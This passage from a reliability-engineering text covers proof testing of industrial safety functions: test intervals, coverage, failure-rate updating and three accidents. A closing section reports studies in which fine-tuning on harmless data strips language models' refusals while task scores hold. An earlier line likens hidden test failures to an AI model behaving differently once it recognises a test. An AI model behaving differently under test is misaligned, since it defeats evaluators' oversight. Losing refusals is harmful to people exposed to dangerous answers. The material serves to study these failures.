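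failure-finding interval = 2 × permitted unavailability × mean time between failures

The mean time between failures is 1/λ and the permitted unavailability is the required PFDavg, so this is the same equation. A safeguard that must be available 99% of the time needs checking at intervals of 2% of its mean time between failures.

Moubray's second formula starts from the acceptable mean time between accidents, which he called multiple failures because the protected equipment and its safeguard have both failed. The interval is twice the safeguard's mean time between failures, multiplied by the mean time between demands and divided by that acceptable time. For the vessel this is 2 × 57 × 10 / 2,000 = 0.57 years, or 5,000 hours again.

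### When the test itself takes the safeguard out of service

So far a shorter interval has always meant a lower PFDavg. This stops being true if the plant keeps running during the test with its safeguard switched off. If each test takes t hours, the function is out of service for a fraction t/τ of the time, and the total is:

PFDavg ≈ λτ/2 + t/τ

The first term grows with τ and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero:

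λ/2 − t/τ² = 0, so τ = √(2t/λ)

With t = 4 hours and λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the best interval is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks.

| Interval | Hidden failures | Time spent testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 0.0005 | 0.0080 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0010 | 0.0040 | 0.0050 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0040 |
| 4,000 hours | 0.0040 | 0.0010 | 0.0050 |
| 8,760 hours | 0.0088 | 0.0005 | 0.0092 |

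At the optimum the two contributions are equal. The total changes slowly near this point. Doubling or halving the interval raises the total by only 25%, so rounding 2,000 hours to three months makes little difference. But the total can never be lower than √(2λt), here 0.004. No interval would achieve a PFDavg of 0.003, which would require a quicker test, a better valve or a second channel. The earlier target of 0.005 requires an interval between 1,000 and 4,000 hours, so the six-month schedule no longer quite meets it.

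The second term disappears if the plant stops for the test or another safeguard takes over during it. More frequent tests then always lower the calculated PFDavg, although each test can also introduce faults, and the practical limit is cost. By the same algebra, the cheapest interval is √(2c/(DλC)), where c is the cost of a test, C is the cost of an accident and D is the demand rate. For the vessel, with $20,000 per test and $100 million per accident, this is a little under six months. The required PFDavg still applies, even when an accident would cost the owner little.

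### Estimating the failure rate from test records

Once the plant is running, each proof test adds evidence about the failure rate λ. At a conference in 2008, Hauge and Lundteigen said that the industry had no consistent procedure for using this evidence to update failure rates or adjust test intervals. Their guidelines provide one. The latest revision is the *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) from SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Hauge worked.

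The simplest estimate of the dangerous undetected failure rate, λ, is the number of such failures, x, divided by the total time in service, T, of all comparable components. Hauge and Lundteigen give the example of 35 blowdown valves, which release gas from process equipment in an emergency. The designers assumed λ = 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. In three years the valves accumulated 920,000 hours in service and had one dangerous undetected failure, so the estimate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

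One failure is thin evidence. A 90% confidence interval shows the range of rates that fit the record, and its limits come from the chi-squared distribution:

lower limit = χ²(0.05; 2x) / 2T, upper limit = χ²(0.95; 2x + 2) / 2T

The first number in brackets is the cumulative probability and the second is the degrees of freedom. For the valves, the interval is from 0.06 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The upper limit is nearly a hundred times the lower, and the designers' figure is well inside the interval.

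If the tests have found no failures, the estimate x/T is zero, which is not credible, but the record still sets an upper bound on λ. The probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT), which is 10% when λ = 2.3/T. At any higher rate, the probability of at least one failure would have been above 90%. For the 35 valves, the bound would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

By the same formula, ten years of tests without a failure on the single vessel function show only that λ is below 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, thirteen times the assumed value. Confirming the assumed 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour with 90% confidence would take 131 years of service without a failure, which a site with 13 such functions would accumulate in about ten years.

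Hauge and Lundteigen therefore combine a short record with the design estimate, using Bayesian updating. This treats the design estimate as if it were an earlier record, with γ failures in α hours, and adds the new data to it:

updated λ = (γ + x) / (α + T)

The values of α and γ depend on how uncertain the design estimate is. The engineer gives a second, conservative rate, λ_CE, and calculates α = λ/(λ_CE − λ)² and γ = αλ. By default λ_CE is twice λ, because the spread in offshore failure data is typically about as large as the mean. With this default, the design estimate counts as one failure in 1/λ hours, which is 345,000 hours for the valves. Adding one failure in 920,000 hours gives a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

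This rule would give too much weight to a very low design estimate. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would count as much as more than 10,000 years of service, and no plant's record could outweigh it. Hauge and Lundteigen therefore never let the conservative estimate, λ_CE, go below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for any field equipment. With this minimum, the 10⁻⁸ design estimate counts only as much as about five years of service.

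Hauge and Lundteigen would drop the design estimate once the record is about as precise as typical design data, by which they mean that the upper confidence limit is no more than about three times the estimate from the record. Their rule of thumb is that the number of failures multiplied by the hours in service should exceed three million. Hours in service are a poor guide to this precision, because the ratio of the upper limit to the estimate depends only on the number of failures. The ratio is 4.7 for one failure, 3.1 for two and 2.6 for three. They acknowledge that a record with a single failure does not strictly meet the condition, however long it is.

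### Changing the interval

Hauge and Lundteigen give a rule for doubling or halving the test interval. The plant may consider doubling it if the estimated failure rate is less than half the design rate and the whole 90% confidence interval lies below the design rate. It must halve the test interval if the estimate is more than twice the design rate and the whole confidence interval lies above the design rate. In one of their examples, 800 smoke detectors with a design rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour should have had about 11 failures in two years, but tests found two. The estimate is 0.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the upper confidence limit is 0.45 × 10⁻⁶, so the plant may consider doubling the interval.

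For smaller changes, the plant multiplies the old interval by the ratio of the design rate to the updated rate, then rounds the result towards the old interval, to one of eight standard lengths between 1 and 36 months. A full doubling or halving must also pass the confidence test. No interval may exceed 36 months, the longest time between planned shutdowns on Norwegian installations. The first two rows of the table show Hauge and Lundteigen's results for the 35 valves, which start with yearly tests. The third row shows the result of the same steps for a worse record.

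| Failures in three years | Updated rate per hour | Interval from the ratio | New interval | PFDavg at the new interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 43 months | 24 months | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 22 months | 18 months | 0.010 |
| 6 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 months | 9 months | 0.018 |

The original design had a PFDavg of 0.0127. In the first two rows, rounding down leaves a safety margin. In the third, the six failures are more than twice the 2.7 expected at the design rate, but the lower confidence limit is still just below that rate, so the rule does not require halving the interval. Rounding towards the old interval then leaves the valves with a PFDavg more than 40% above the original figure. Requiring strong evidence before any change protects against both needless testing and unsafe extensions. However, an operator who cares mainly about safety might reasonably accept weaker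 evidence for shortening an interval than for lengthening one.

*New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020), a later paper from SINTEF and NTNU, offers a second way to judge an interval, by comparing the PFD a group of components has achieved with its PFD budget. For the third row, this comparison would show the shortfall directly.

Hauge and Lundteigen advise against changing an interval on the numbers alone. Someone has to check that staff reported every failure and classified it correctly, that the record covers the equipment now installed, and that the tests could have found the failures in question. A much longer interval may also let a valve wear out before its next test, which breaks the assumption of a constant failure rate. If several pressure transmitters have failed because of the same calibration error, the remedy is to correct the calibration, as more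 testing would only find the same error again. *Is it possible to extend proof test intervals*, advice on such reviews from the consultancy exida, says that plant managers should know in advance that an extension may not be possible.

### Test records from Norway's offshore platforms

Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, publishes test results for safety equipment from all production operators on the Norwegian continental shelf. The companies report their own routine tests. The table below gives the mean share of tests that failed. The number of tests is approximate because it is the average per facility multiplied by the number of facilities.

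| Equipment | Tests in 2025 | Failed, 2025 | Failed, 2024 | Long-run mean | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 33,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 17,400 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, closing | 840 | 1.3% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Riser shutdown valves, leakage | 480 | 1.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valves | 7,300 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2% |
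| Blowdown valves | 3,250 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5,000 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 4% |
| Deluge valves | 2,000 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1% |

Riser shutdown valves isolate the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, downhole safety valves close a well below the surface, and deluge valves release water onto a fire. The detectors fail far less often than most of the valves.

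Scheduled tests come at the end of the interval, when the probability of a hidden failure is highest, so the share of tests that fail is close to λτ, or twice PFDavg. A failure share of 1.9% for downhole valves corresponds to a PFDavg of about 0.0095. To calculate λ, an engineer also needs the test interval τ, which the summary table doesn't give. If operators tested the riser valves yearly, a failure share of 1.3% would mean λ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

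The share of leakage tests that riser valves failed rose eightfold from 2024 to 2025, but both years' figures reflect only a few failures. Havtil calculates the share for each facility and then averages across facilities, giving each equal weight however many tests it did. A typical facility did seven leakage tests in 2025, so one failure there was 14% of its tests and raised the national mean by 0.2 percentage points. About eight such failures would produce the 2025 figure, and one would account for most of the 2024 figure. The long-run mean is therefore a better basis for choosing a test interval than either year's figure.

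Test results also differ widely between facilities. In 2025, 26 of the 85 facilities that tested downhole valves exceeded the 2% norm, although the national mean was below it. An engineer who takes λ from national data may therefore be badly wrong about a particular platform, at least until that platform's own tests have produced a few failures.

### The objection that manufacturers' failure rates are too low

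If the assumed failure rate is too low, the interval will be too long by the same factor. Manufacturers' figures can be a tenth of the rates that plants record. In the vessel example, a manufacturer's λ of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would allow an interval of 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. If the true rate were 2 × 10⁻⁶, PFDavg would be about 0.05 instead of 0.005, and an accident would be ten times as likely as the owner believed. Hauge and colleagues warn that calculations done uncritically can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures.

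The usual reply, that test results will correct a provisional first interval, holds only if the tests come soon enough. Suppose a site has 25 such functions. With yearly tests, it would find about two failures in five years at the true rate, compared with the 0.2 predicted from the manufacturer's figure. With the six-year interval, it would do no tests in those five years and find no failures, so the long interval based on an optimistic rate would delay the evidence that the rate was wrong.

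The limits in the Norwegian procedure reduce this problem. The 36-month cap means the first evidence arrives sooner, and the floor on λ_CE keeps an implausibly low rate from outweighing that evidence. Vatn's cautious starting value helps less, because a 20% margin offsets little of a tenfold error. A new plant with only a manufacturer's figure is better off basing its first interval on field data from similar equipment, then lengthening it later if its own records support that.

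### Postponed tests

Plants often test late. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed Norwegian installations nearly doubled in 2025, to its highest level since 2015. The backlog includes all planned maintenance, not only proof tests. The safety-critical part fell somewhat, but several facilities still did not complete safety-critical maintenance by the deadlines they had set.

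When intervals vary in length, the average depends on their squares:

PFDavg ≈ λ(τ₁² + τ₂² + …) / 2(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

Suppose a technician tests the vessel function after 6 months and then not again for 18. There are still two tests in two years, but PFDavg is 0.011 instead of 0.0088, which moves the function from SIL 2 to SIL 1. An early test doesn't make up for an equally late one, because the probability of failure is highest during the extra months, reaching 2.6% by the end of the 18 months.

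Anyone asked to approve a delay can use this formula to check whether the function will still meet its target, and can ask for a temporary safeguard if it won't. Havtil expects companies to assess overdue work both item by item and in combination. Ten small delays on one platform can matter more than a single long one, particularly if they affect safeguards that back each other up.

### Counting real demands as tests

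Real demands can also reveal hidden faults, so Hauge and Lundteigen recommend reviewing the automatic shutdown report after every shutdown and investigating each failure. The report lists which valves moved and which did not. Any dangerous hidden failures found this way belong in the record with those from proof tests, because leaving them out would make the estimate of λ too low.

A successful demand can replace a proof test only if it checked the same things. The Norwegian data include separate tests for whether riser valves close and whether they leak when closed, and a shutdown normally reveals only a failure to close. If the demand exercised everything the proof test covers and somebody recorded the result for each part, the interval can restart from that date. A planned annual shutdown that operates the same valves is predictable enough to schedule as a test.

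Demand records can also change the target. IEC 61511's second edition encourages plants to collect data on upsets and demands, and Process Engineering's *Optimising the proof test burden* suggests that reviewing the required PFDavg against these data may be the cheapest way to justify a longer interval. The review can also tighten the target, because the required PFD falls as the demand rate rises (NTNU and SINTEF, 2025). If the vessel has three demands in ten years instead of the expected one, the best estimate of the demand rate triples and the required PFDavg falls from 0.005 to 0.0017. Three events are too few to rule out the original assumption of 0.1 demands a year, since the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 0.78. But if the higher rate is correct, no test interval will meet the target with a single channel that is out of service for four hours at each test, because its PFDavg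 cannot go below 0.004.

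## What a proof test finds, misses and damages

The formula λτ/2 assumes that each proof test reveals every hidden failure and leaves the equipment working. Real tests often don't meet either assumption. A technician who watches a valve close learns that it moves, but not whether it leaks when shut. The technician may also forget to switch the safety function back on after the test. Testing more often is a poor way to fix either problem.

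### Test coverage

Coverage, C, divides hidden failures into those a test can reveal and those it misses. The first kind occur at a rate of Cλ and stay hidden for half a test interval on average. The others occur at a rate of (1 − C)λ, and unless a demand exposes them they stay hidden until somebody replaces the equipment. If its service life is L, that takes L/2 on average:

PFDavg ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

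The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020), a guideline for offshore operators, uses the same formula. It allows L to be the time between complete overhauls if the overhaul reveals everything the routine test misses. For a failure that nobody tests for, L has to be the full lifetime.

In the pressure vessel example, λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the test is yearly. Suppose the test reveals 70% of hidden failures and the equipment stays in service for 20 years, or 175,200 hours. The failures it can reveal contribute 0.006 to PFDavg and the missed ones contribute 0.053. The total is 0.059 instead of 0.009, which takes the function from SIL 2 well into SIL 1. (The straight-line approximation makes this about 4% too high.)

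Missed failures accumulate, so the function becomes less reliable with age. Its average probability of failure rises from 0.009 in the first year to about 0.10 in the twentieth, even if the function passes every test. The table compares some ways to improve the 20-year figure.

| Plan | PFDavg |
|---|---|
| Yearly test, 70% coverage, replacement after 20 years | 0.059 |
| Monthly test instead of yearly | 0.053 |
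| Replacement after 10 years | 0.032 |
| Coverage of 90% | 0.025 |
| Replacement after 5 years | 0.019 |

Testing twelve times as often reduces PFDavg by only a tenth. The function would stay in SIL 2 for 20 years with yearly tests only if each test revealed more than 99% of hidden failures.

Incomplete test coverage affects redundant systems even more. With perfect tests, two such channels have a PFDavg of 0.00054 if common causes account for 5% of failures. At 70% coverage this rises to about 0.007, more than thirteen times as high, because missed failures can build up in both channels over the years.

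### Where coverage figures come from

An engineer can estimate coverage by listing the ways a component can fail, giving each a rate, and marking those the test would reveal. Coverage, C, is the marked failures' share of the total rate. Manufacturers of certified equipment often publish this figure, but it applies only if the plant performs the test the manufacturer assumed. Merten (2025), in *Safety: Understanding SIL, Cpt and PFDavg*, gives typical ranges of 85–95% for pressure transmitters, 95–99% for logic units and 50–95% for valves.

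Valves have the widest range because their coverage depends so much on the test. According to Valve Magazine (2017), a test that only confirms full travel is typically about 70% effective, and may be much less effective if the valve has to shut tightly. The next table applies coverage figures from these ranges to the parts of the vessel function, assuming yearly tests and a 20-year life.

| Part | Coverage | From failures the test reveals | From failures it misses | PFDavg |
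|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 90% | 0.0020 | 0.0044 | 0.0064 |
| Logic unit | 97% | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0007 |
| Valve | 70% | 0.0043 | 0.0368 | 0.0411 |
| Whole function | | 0.0067 | 0.0414 | 0.0481 |

The valve now accounts for 85% of the total, compared with 70% when the tests were perfect. Its PFDavg would be 0.064 with coverage at the bottom of Merten's range and 0.012 at the top, so the choice of coverage figure can change the result more than fivefold. Gabriel and colleagues found that manufacturers still published little coverage data, especially for valves. Much of the coverage data engineers use comes from expert judgement.

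Test records can't correct a wrong value of C, because they contain only the failures that the test revealed. At 70% coverage, a long record for the vessel function would give a λ of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Using that value in λτ/2 would give 0.006, about a tenth of the real figure. SINTEF's *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (2021) notes that Norway's national test results mostly leave out failures found outside tests, so rates based on them may be too low for equipment such as valves and fire doors. Better evidence about coverage comes from equipment that passed its last test and then failed on a demand, or was found faulty when a workshop dismantled it.

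### Partial-stroke tests of valves

A complete test can be impractical. Gabriel and colleagues note that deliberately upsetting the process to test a safeguard is often infeasible or even dangerous. Some plants stop production only once every few years, so they can seldom close a large shut-off valve completely. Between shutdowns, they can do a partial-stroke test, which moves the valve a little way towards closed and back while the process keeps running. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it can close fully and seal.

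HSE works through an example with invented failure rates, for a plant that shuts down every four years.

| Failure | Rate per year | Revealed by a partial stroke? |
|---|---|---|
| Solenoid does not vent the air that holds the valve open | 0.005 | Yes |
| Valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| Valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown failures | 0.006 | No |

The partial stroke reveals failures with a combined rate of 0.009 out of 0.016 per year, so its coverage is 56%. With only a full test every four years, the valve's PFDavg is 0.016 × 4/2 = 0.032. With a partial stroke every three months as well, the failures it reveals contribute 0.001 and the rest contribute 0.014, for a total of 0.015. Even hourly strokes could not reduce the total below 0.014. A full test every two years, with no partial strokes, would give 0.016, so the quarterly strokes reduce PFDavg slightly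 more than one extra shutdown every four years would.

HSE's example assumes that the test at each shutdown finds everything. Gabriel and colleagues drop this assumption and allow for three levels of testing. In the notation used here, if a partial test with coverage Cₚ takes place at intervals of τₚ, their formula for one channel is:

PFDavg ≈ (λ/2)[Cₚτₚ + (C − Cₚ)τ + (1 − C)L]

Typical intervals for the regular test are one to three years, or up to five in petrochemical plants. The suggested value for L, the time until a complete workshop overhaul or replacement, is 15 to 20 years, or in the worst case the 30 to 40 years that the plant operates.

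In Merten's example of a certified valve, partial-stroke tests have a coverage of 65% and full-stroke tests 90%. If the valve has the same failure rate as the vessel's valve, is fully stroked every year and has a 20-year life, its PFDavg is 0.018. Adding quarterly partial strokes lowers this to 0.015, a reduction of 17%, compared with more than half in HSE's example. Partial strokes help most when the full test is thorough but rare, and they don't help with failures that both tests miss.

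Engineers sometimes want to count the partial stroke as a diagnostic test, which would remove the failures it reveals from λ. SINTEF cites a suggested minimum of 100 diagnostic tests per demand and concludes that partial strokes are normally too infrequent to qualify. With one demand every ten years, the minimum would be ten tests a year, and quarterly strokes provide only four.

The test can also shut the plant down by accident if the valve travels too far. Some plants prevent this with a mechanical stop that blocks further travel, but the valve then cannot close fully if a demand arrives during the test.

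### Test-independent failures

Some faults escape a test because its conditions differ from those of a real demand, a problem that also arises when an AI model recognises a test and behaves differently. Hauge and colleagues call these test-independent failures. Their method, known as PDS, gives these failures a separate term, P_TIF. This is the probability that a component fails to do its job because of a hidden fault that functional testing cannot detect. The method adds it to the usual figure:

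total probability of failure = PFDavg + P_TIF

P_TIF is the chance that a component will fail on a demand immediately after passing its test. It doesn't depend on the test interval, so it shifts the whole sawtooth upwards.

Several of Hauge and colleagues' examples come from shortcuts in the test. A technician may check a gas detector by feeding test gas through a special port, which doesn't show whether dirt has blocked the main openings. Applying pressure directly to a transmitter's diaphragm doesn't test the pipe that connects it to the vessel. A valve whose actuator (the device that moves it) is too weak may close in a test but not against the high pressure of a real emergency. A software error in new shutdown logic can go undetected because the test didn't try every combination of causes and effects. Most such faults are systematic, but wear can also cause one, such as an internal leak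 that a travel test doesn't show.

An engineer can represent an imperfect test by P_TIF, which stays constant over time, or by a coverage formula, in which missed failures accumulate. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, give no general rule for choosing between them. They suggest P_TIF for a fire detector in the wrong place, because the chance that it misses a fire may not depend on how often anyone tests it. By the same reasoning, coverage suits a valve seat that wears a little more each year. Using both for the same fault would count it twice.

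Values for P_TIF rest on weak evidence. SINTEF's *Reliability Data for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010) recommends 0.001 for a smoke detector, based on expert judgement and the assumption that smoke can reach the detector. At the handbook's failure rate of 0.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, yearly tests give a PFDavg of 0.003, so P_TIF makes up a quarter of the combined 0.004. The 2003 and 2004 editions gave a range of 0.001 to 0.05 for different types of fire. At 0.05, the faults no test can find would contribute more than ten times as much as the others, so the test interval would have little effect on the total.

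For a pair of components where either one is enough, the PDS method multiplies P_TIF by the common-cause share β. With β at 5%, a P_TIF of 0.001 becomes 0.00005. This reduction is doubtful for design errors. If a designer has specified an actuator that is too weak, two identical valves on the same pipe will probably both fail, so the pair's P_TIF is close to that of one valve. The reduction is easier to justify for channels of different makes that measure different things, such as pressure and temperature.

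A realistic test, such as raising the pressure in the vessel itself, can reveal some failures that would otherwise be test-independent. Where such a test is too dangerous, a trial before start-up or a calculation of the actuator's spare force can at least reduce the uncertainty.

### Faults that testing introduces

To test a safeguard, technicians often close isolation valves, switch off alarms or bypass the shutdown signal. Failing to reverse any of these steps can leave the safeguard disabled. Hauge and colleagues mention bypasses left in place after maintenance.

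Suppose each test leaves the safeguard disabled with probability g, and only the next test reveals it. The safeguard is then dead for the whole interval with probability g. Otherwise it starts the interval working and can fail in the usual way:

PFDavg ≈ g + (1 − g)λτ/2

As τ shrinks, the second term approaches zero and PFDavg approaches g. More frequent tests correct each mistake sooner but create more opportunities for new ones, and the two effects cancel. If one test in 200 leaves the vessel function disabled, PFDavg is 0.014 with yearly tests and 0.006 with monthly ones, and no schedule can bring it below 0.005.

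A check immediately after the test is more effective than extra tests. If a second person catches nine out of ten mistakes, g falls from 0.005 to 0.0005. A control-room operator who notices a bypassed detector on the panel has a similar effect. Redundancy helps less if the same technician works on both channels on the same day, because one misunderstanding can disable both.

In SINTEF's 2010 handbook, 60% of the recorded causes of critical smoke-detector failures are maintenance errors and 40% are expected wear. This suggests that human work on a detector can cause more failures than ageing. However, the 60% is not an estimate of g, because these failures include false alarms and maintenance covers more than testing.

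Tests can also cause lasting damage that later tests don't reveal. For example, closing a valve may scratch its seat, and a test that checks only travel will miss the resulting leak. If each test adds a probability d of such damage, the average over the valve's life is about dL/(2τ), which increases as tests become more frequent. Adding this to λτ/2 gives a best interval of:

τ = √(dL/λ)

With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a 20-year life and an illustrative d of one in 10,000, PFDavg is lowest, at 0.006, when the test interval is 2,960 hours, or about four months. Weekly tests would raise it to 0.052, more than five times the figure for yearly tests.

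### Three Mile Island, Buncefield and Macondo

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the normal supply of water to the steam generators stopped on 28 March 1979. Emergency pumps started as designed, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept the water from reaching the generators. An operator noticed and opened the valves after eight minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) established that staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test of the pumps, but it could not determine why they were closed during the accident. Staff might never have reopened them, or someone might have closed them again by mistake, either after the test or in the first minutes of the accident.

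If staff never reopened the valves after the test, the emergency supply had been unavailable for about two days. The test's last step, a check that both valves were open, should have found the fault. Two lights in the control room also showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and nobody noticed the other. The commission concluded that the eight-minute delay did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion. The damage to the reactor resulted mainly from a relief valve that stuck open and let cooling water escape.

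The Buncefield oil depot in England had a separate switch on each petrol tank to stop filling if the level rose too high. On 11 December 2005 the ordinary gauge on one tank stuck during filling, the switch did not act, and more than 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed before the vapour exploded. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the British regulators' account, traces the switch's failure to a missing padlock. The switch had a test lever, which had to be padlocked in its working position after each test. The installers thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. Without it, the lever could drop to a position where the switch didn't respond to a rising level.

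Contractors had fitted the switch in July 2004, so it could have been disabled for up to 17 months. Lifting the lever for a test showed that the alarm circuit worked, but releasing the lever could disable the switch again. To find the fault, someone had to inspect the lever and padlock after the test, or raise liquid to the switch with the lever as staff normally left it. The gauge had also stuck 14 times since late August. Each time, the tank's remaining automatic protection against an overflow depended on the high-level switch working.

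The blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people. The well had a blowout preventer on the seabed, a stack of valves and rams that could cut the drill pipe and seal the well. If the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure, either of two control pods was meant to close the cutting rams automatically. The US Chemical Safety Board (2014), in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well*, found faults in both. In the blue pod, incorrect wiring had drained a battery that the emergency function needed. In the yellow pod, one of a solenoid valve's two coils was wired backwards. Either coil could open the valve alone, but when both were energised they worked against each other.

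The wiring faults must have been present since the crew lowered the preventer in February, about ten weeks earlier, because nobody could have rewired the pods on the seabed. Routine tests from the rig used its power, so they didn't depend on the batteries. A test that cut the rig's power and signals and checked each pod separately, with both coils energised, should have found both faults. The US regulator began to require a seabed test of this emergency system in October 2010.

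The investigations disagree about what the pods did that night. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that another flat battery in the yellow pod had disabled one of the opposing coils, so the pod happened to work and closed the rams, but they failed to seal the well. An earlier forensic examination by Det Norske Veritas for the federal investigation found it more likely that the rams closed two days later, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered a different mechanism. On either account, both pods had hidden faults, but repairing them might not have stopped the blowout, because the pipe had bent and the rams could not seal around it.

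### Judging a test procedure

Green and Bell divide the writing of a proof-test procedure into five stages. An assessor who receives a finished procedure can use these questions to judge it:

1. Which step reveals each dangerous failure? The calculation should treat any failure without a step as hidden until the equipment's next overhaul or replacement.
2. Does the test run from the process itself to the final action? If the technician simulates a signal, the procedure should name the parts this bypasses and say how else the plant checks them.
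3. How do the pressure, temperature, power supply and required speed compare with those of a real demand? Any difference needs a calculation or a separate trial to justify it.
4. Does the technician record the condition of the equipment before touching it? Cleaning or moving a valve beforehand can free it, so that it passes a test it would otherwise have failed.
5. Are there numerical limits for passing, such as a closing time and a leak rate? "Valve closed" is not enough if the function requires a tight seal within ten seconds.
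6. Does the test check each redundant channel separately, and also with all channels energised as they would be in a demand?
7. Is there a list of every valve, bypass, lever and setting that the test changes, and does a second person confirm that each is back in its working position?
8. Does the coverage figure in the PFDavg calculation belong to this test? A figure for a full stroke with a leak check doesn't apply to a partial stroke.
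9. When is the next complete test or replacement, and who is responsible for it? If the date slips, L grows and the assessor has to recalculate PFDavg.
10. Who revises the procedure when the equipment, software or process changes? An old procedure can miss faults in a new part.

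## How later fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training

A company that fine-tunes a language model for its own work usually checks whether the model has improved at that work. Fine-tuning can also change how the model responds to dangerous requests, because its refusals come from the same weights as all its other answers. In experiments since 2023, some models lost many of their refusals after training on harmless data, and in some cases their scores on ordinary tasks stayed level or improved.

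In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two general-purpose datasets of instructions and answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that both models then gave more harmful responses on average. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal accuracy fell by up to 30% after fine-tuning on a few thousand harmless examples.

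### Refusals before and after fine-tuning

To measure how much safety training has weakened, researchers send a model the same set of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and record the share it answers. They call this share the attack success rate, even in the simplest tests, which use plain requests and no technique for getting past the model's safeguards. It estimates the model's probability of failure on demand for requests like those in the set.

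In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 100 to 5,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. In some runs they changed all of a model's weights, and in others they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs less computation because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. They tested the models on harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark, and another AI model judged the answers. They measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. The figures are averages of two runs.

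| Model and method | Harmful requests answered: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

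When fine-tuning could change all the weights, 100 harmless examples removed most of Llama's refusals. But its MMLU score also fell by 14 points, so a developer who ran a general exam would have noticed a problem. The LoRA run with 5,000 examples is closer to a hidden failure. Llama answered seven times as many harmful requests as before fine-tuning, while its MMLU score fell by only three points and its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose from 83.7% to 86.2%.

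Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained versions of both models on 256 or about 10,000 additional safety examples, and at first these versions answered none of the harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the two Llama versions answered 86% and 60% of the harmful requests. Fine-tuning on Dolly had a similar effect.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained three models on narrower tasks, maths and code. The maths dataset contains about 7,500 school problems with worked solutions, and the code dataset pairs questions with the database queries that answer them. They also used HEx-PHI, but with a different judge. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. The task score is the share of correct answers for maths and the overlap with a reference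 query for code.

| Model and task | Harmful requests answered: before | After | Task score: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 26.4% | 98.3% |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 28.5% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 12.1% | 14.5% | 70.6% | 80.9% |
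| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 12.1% | 21.8% | 78.3% | 99.3% |

(Another table in the paper also gives 27.0% for Qwen after code training.) Task scores and MMLU rose in all six cases, MMLU by up to 1.3 points, so a developer looking only at performance would have judged all six projects successful. Longer training weakened safety further. After twenty passes, Llama answered 14.5% of the harmful requests following maths training and 45% following code training.

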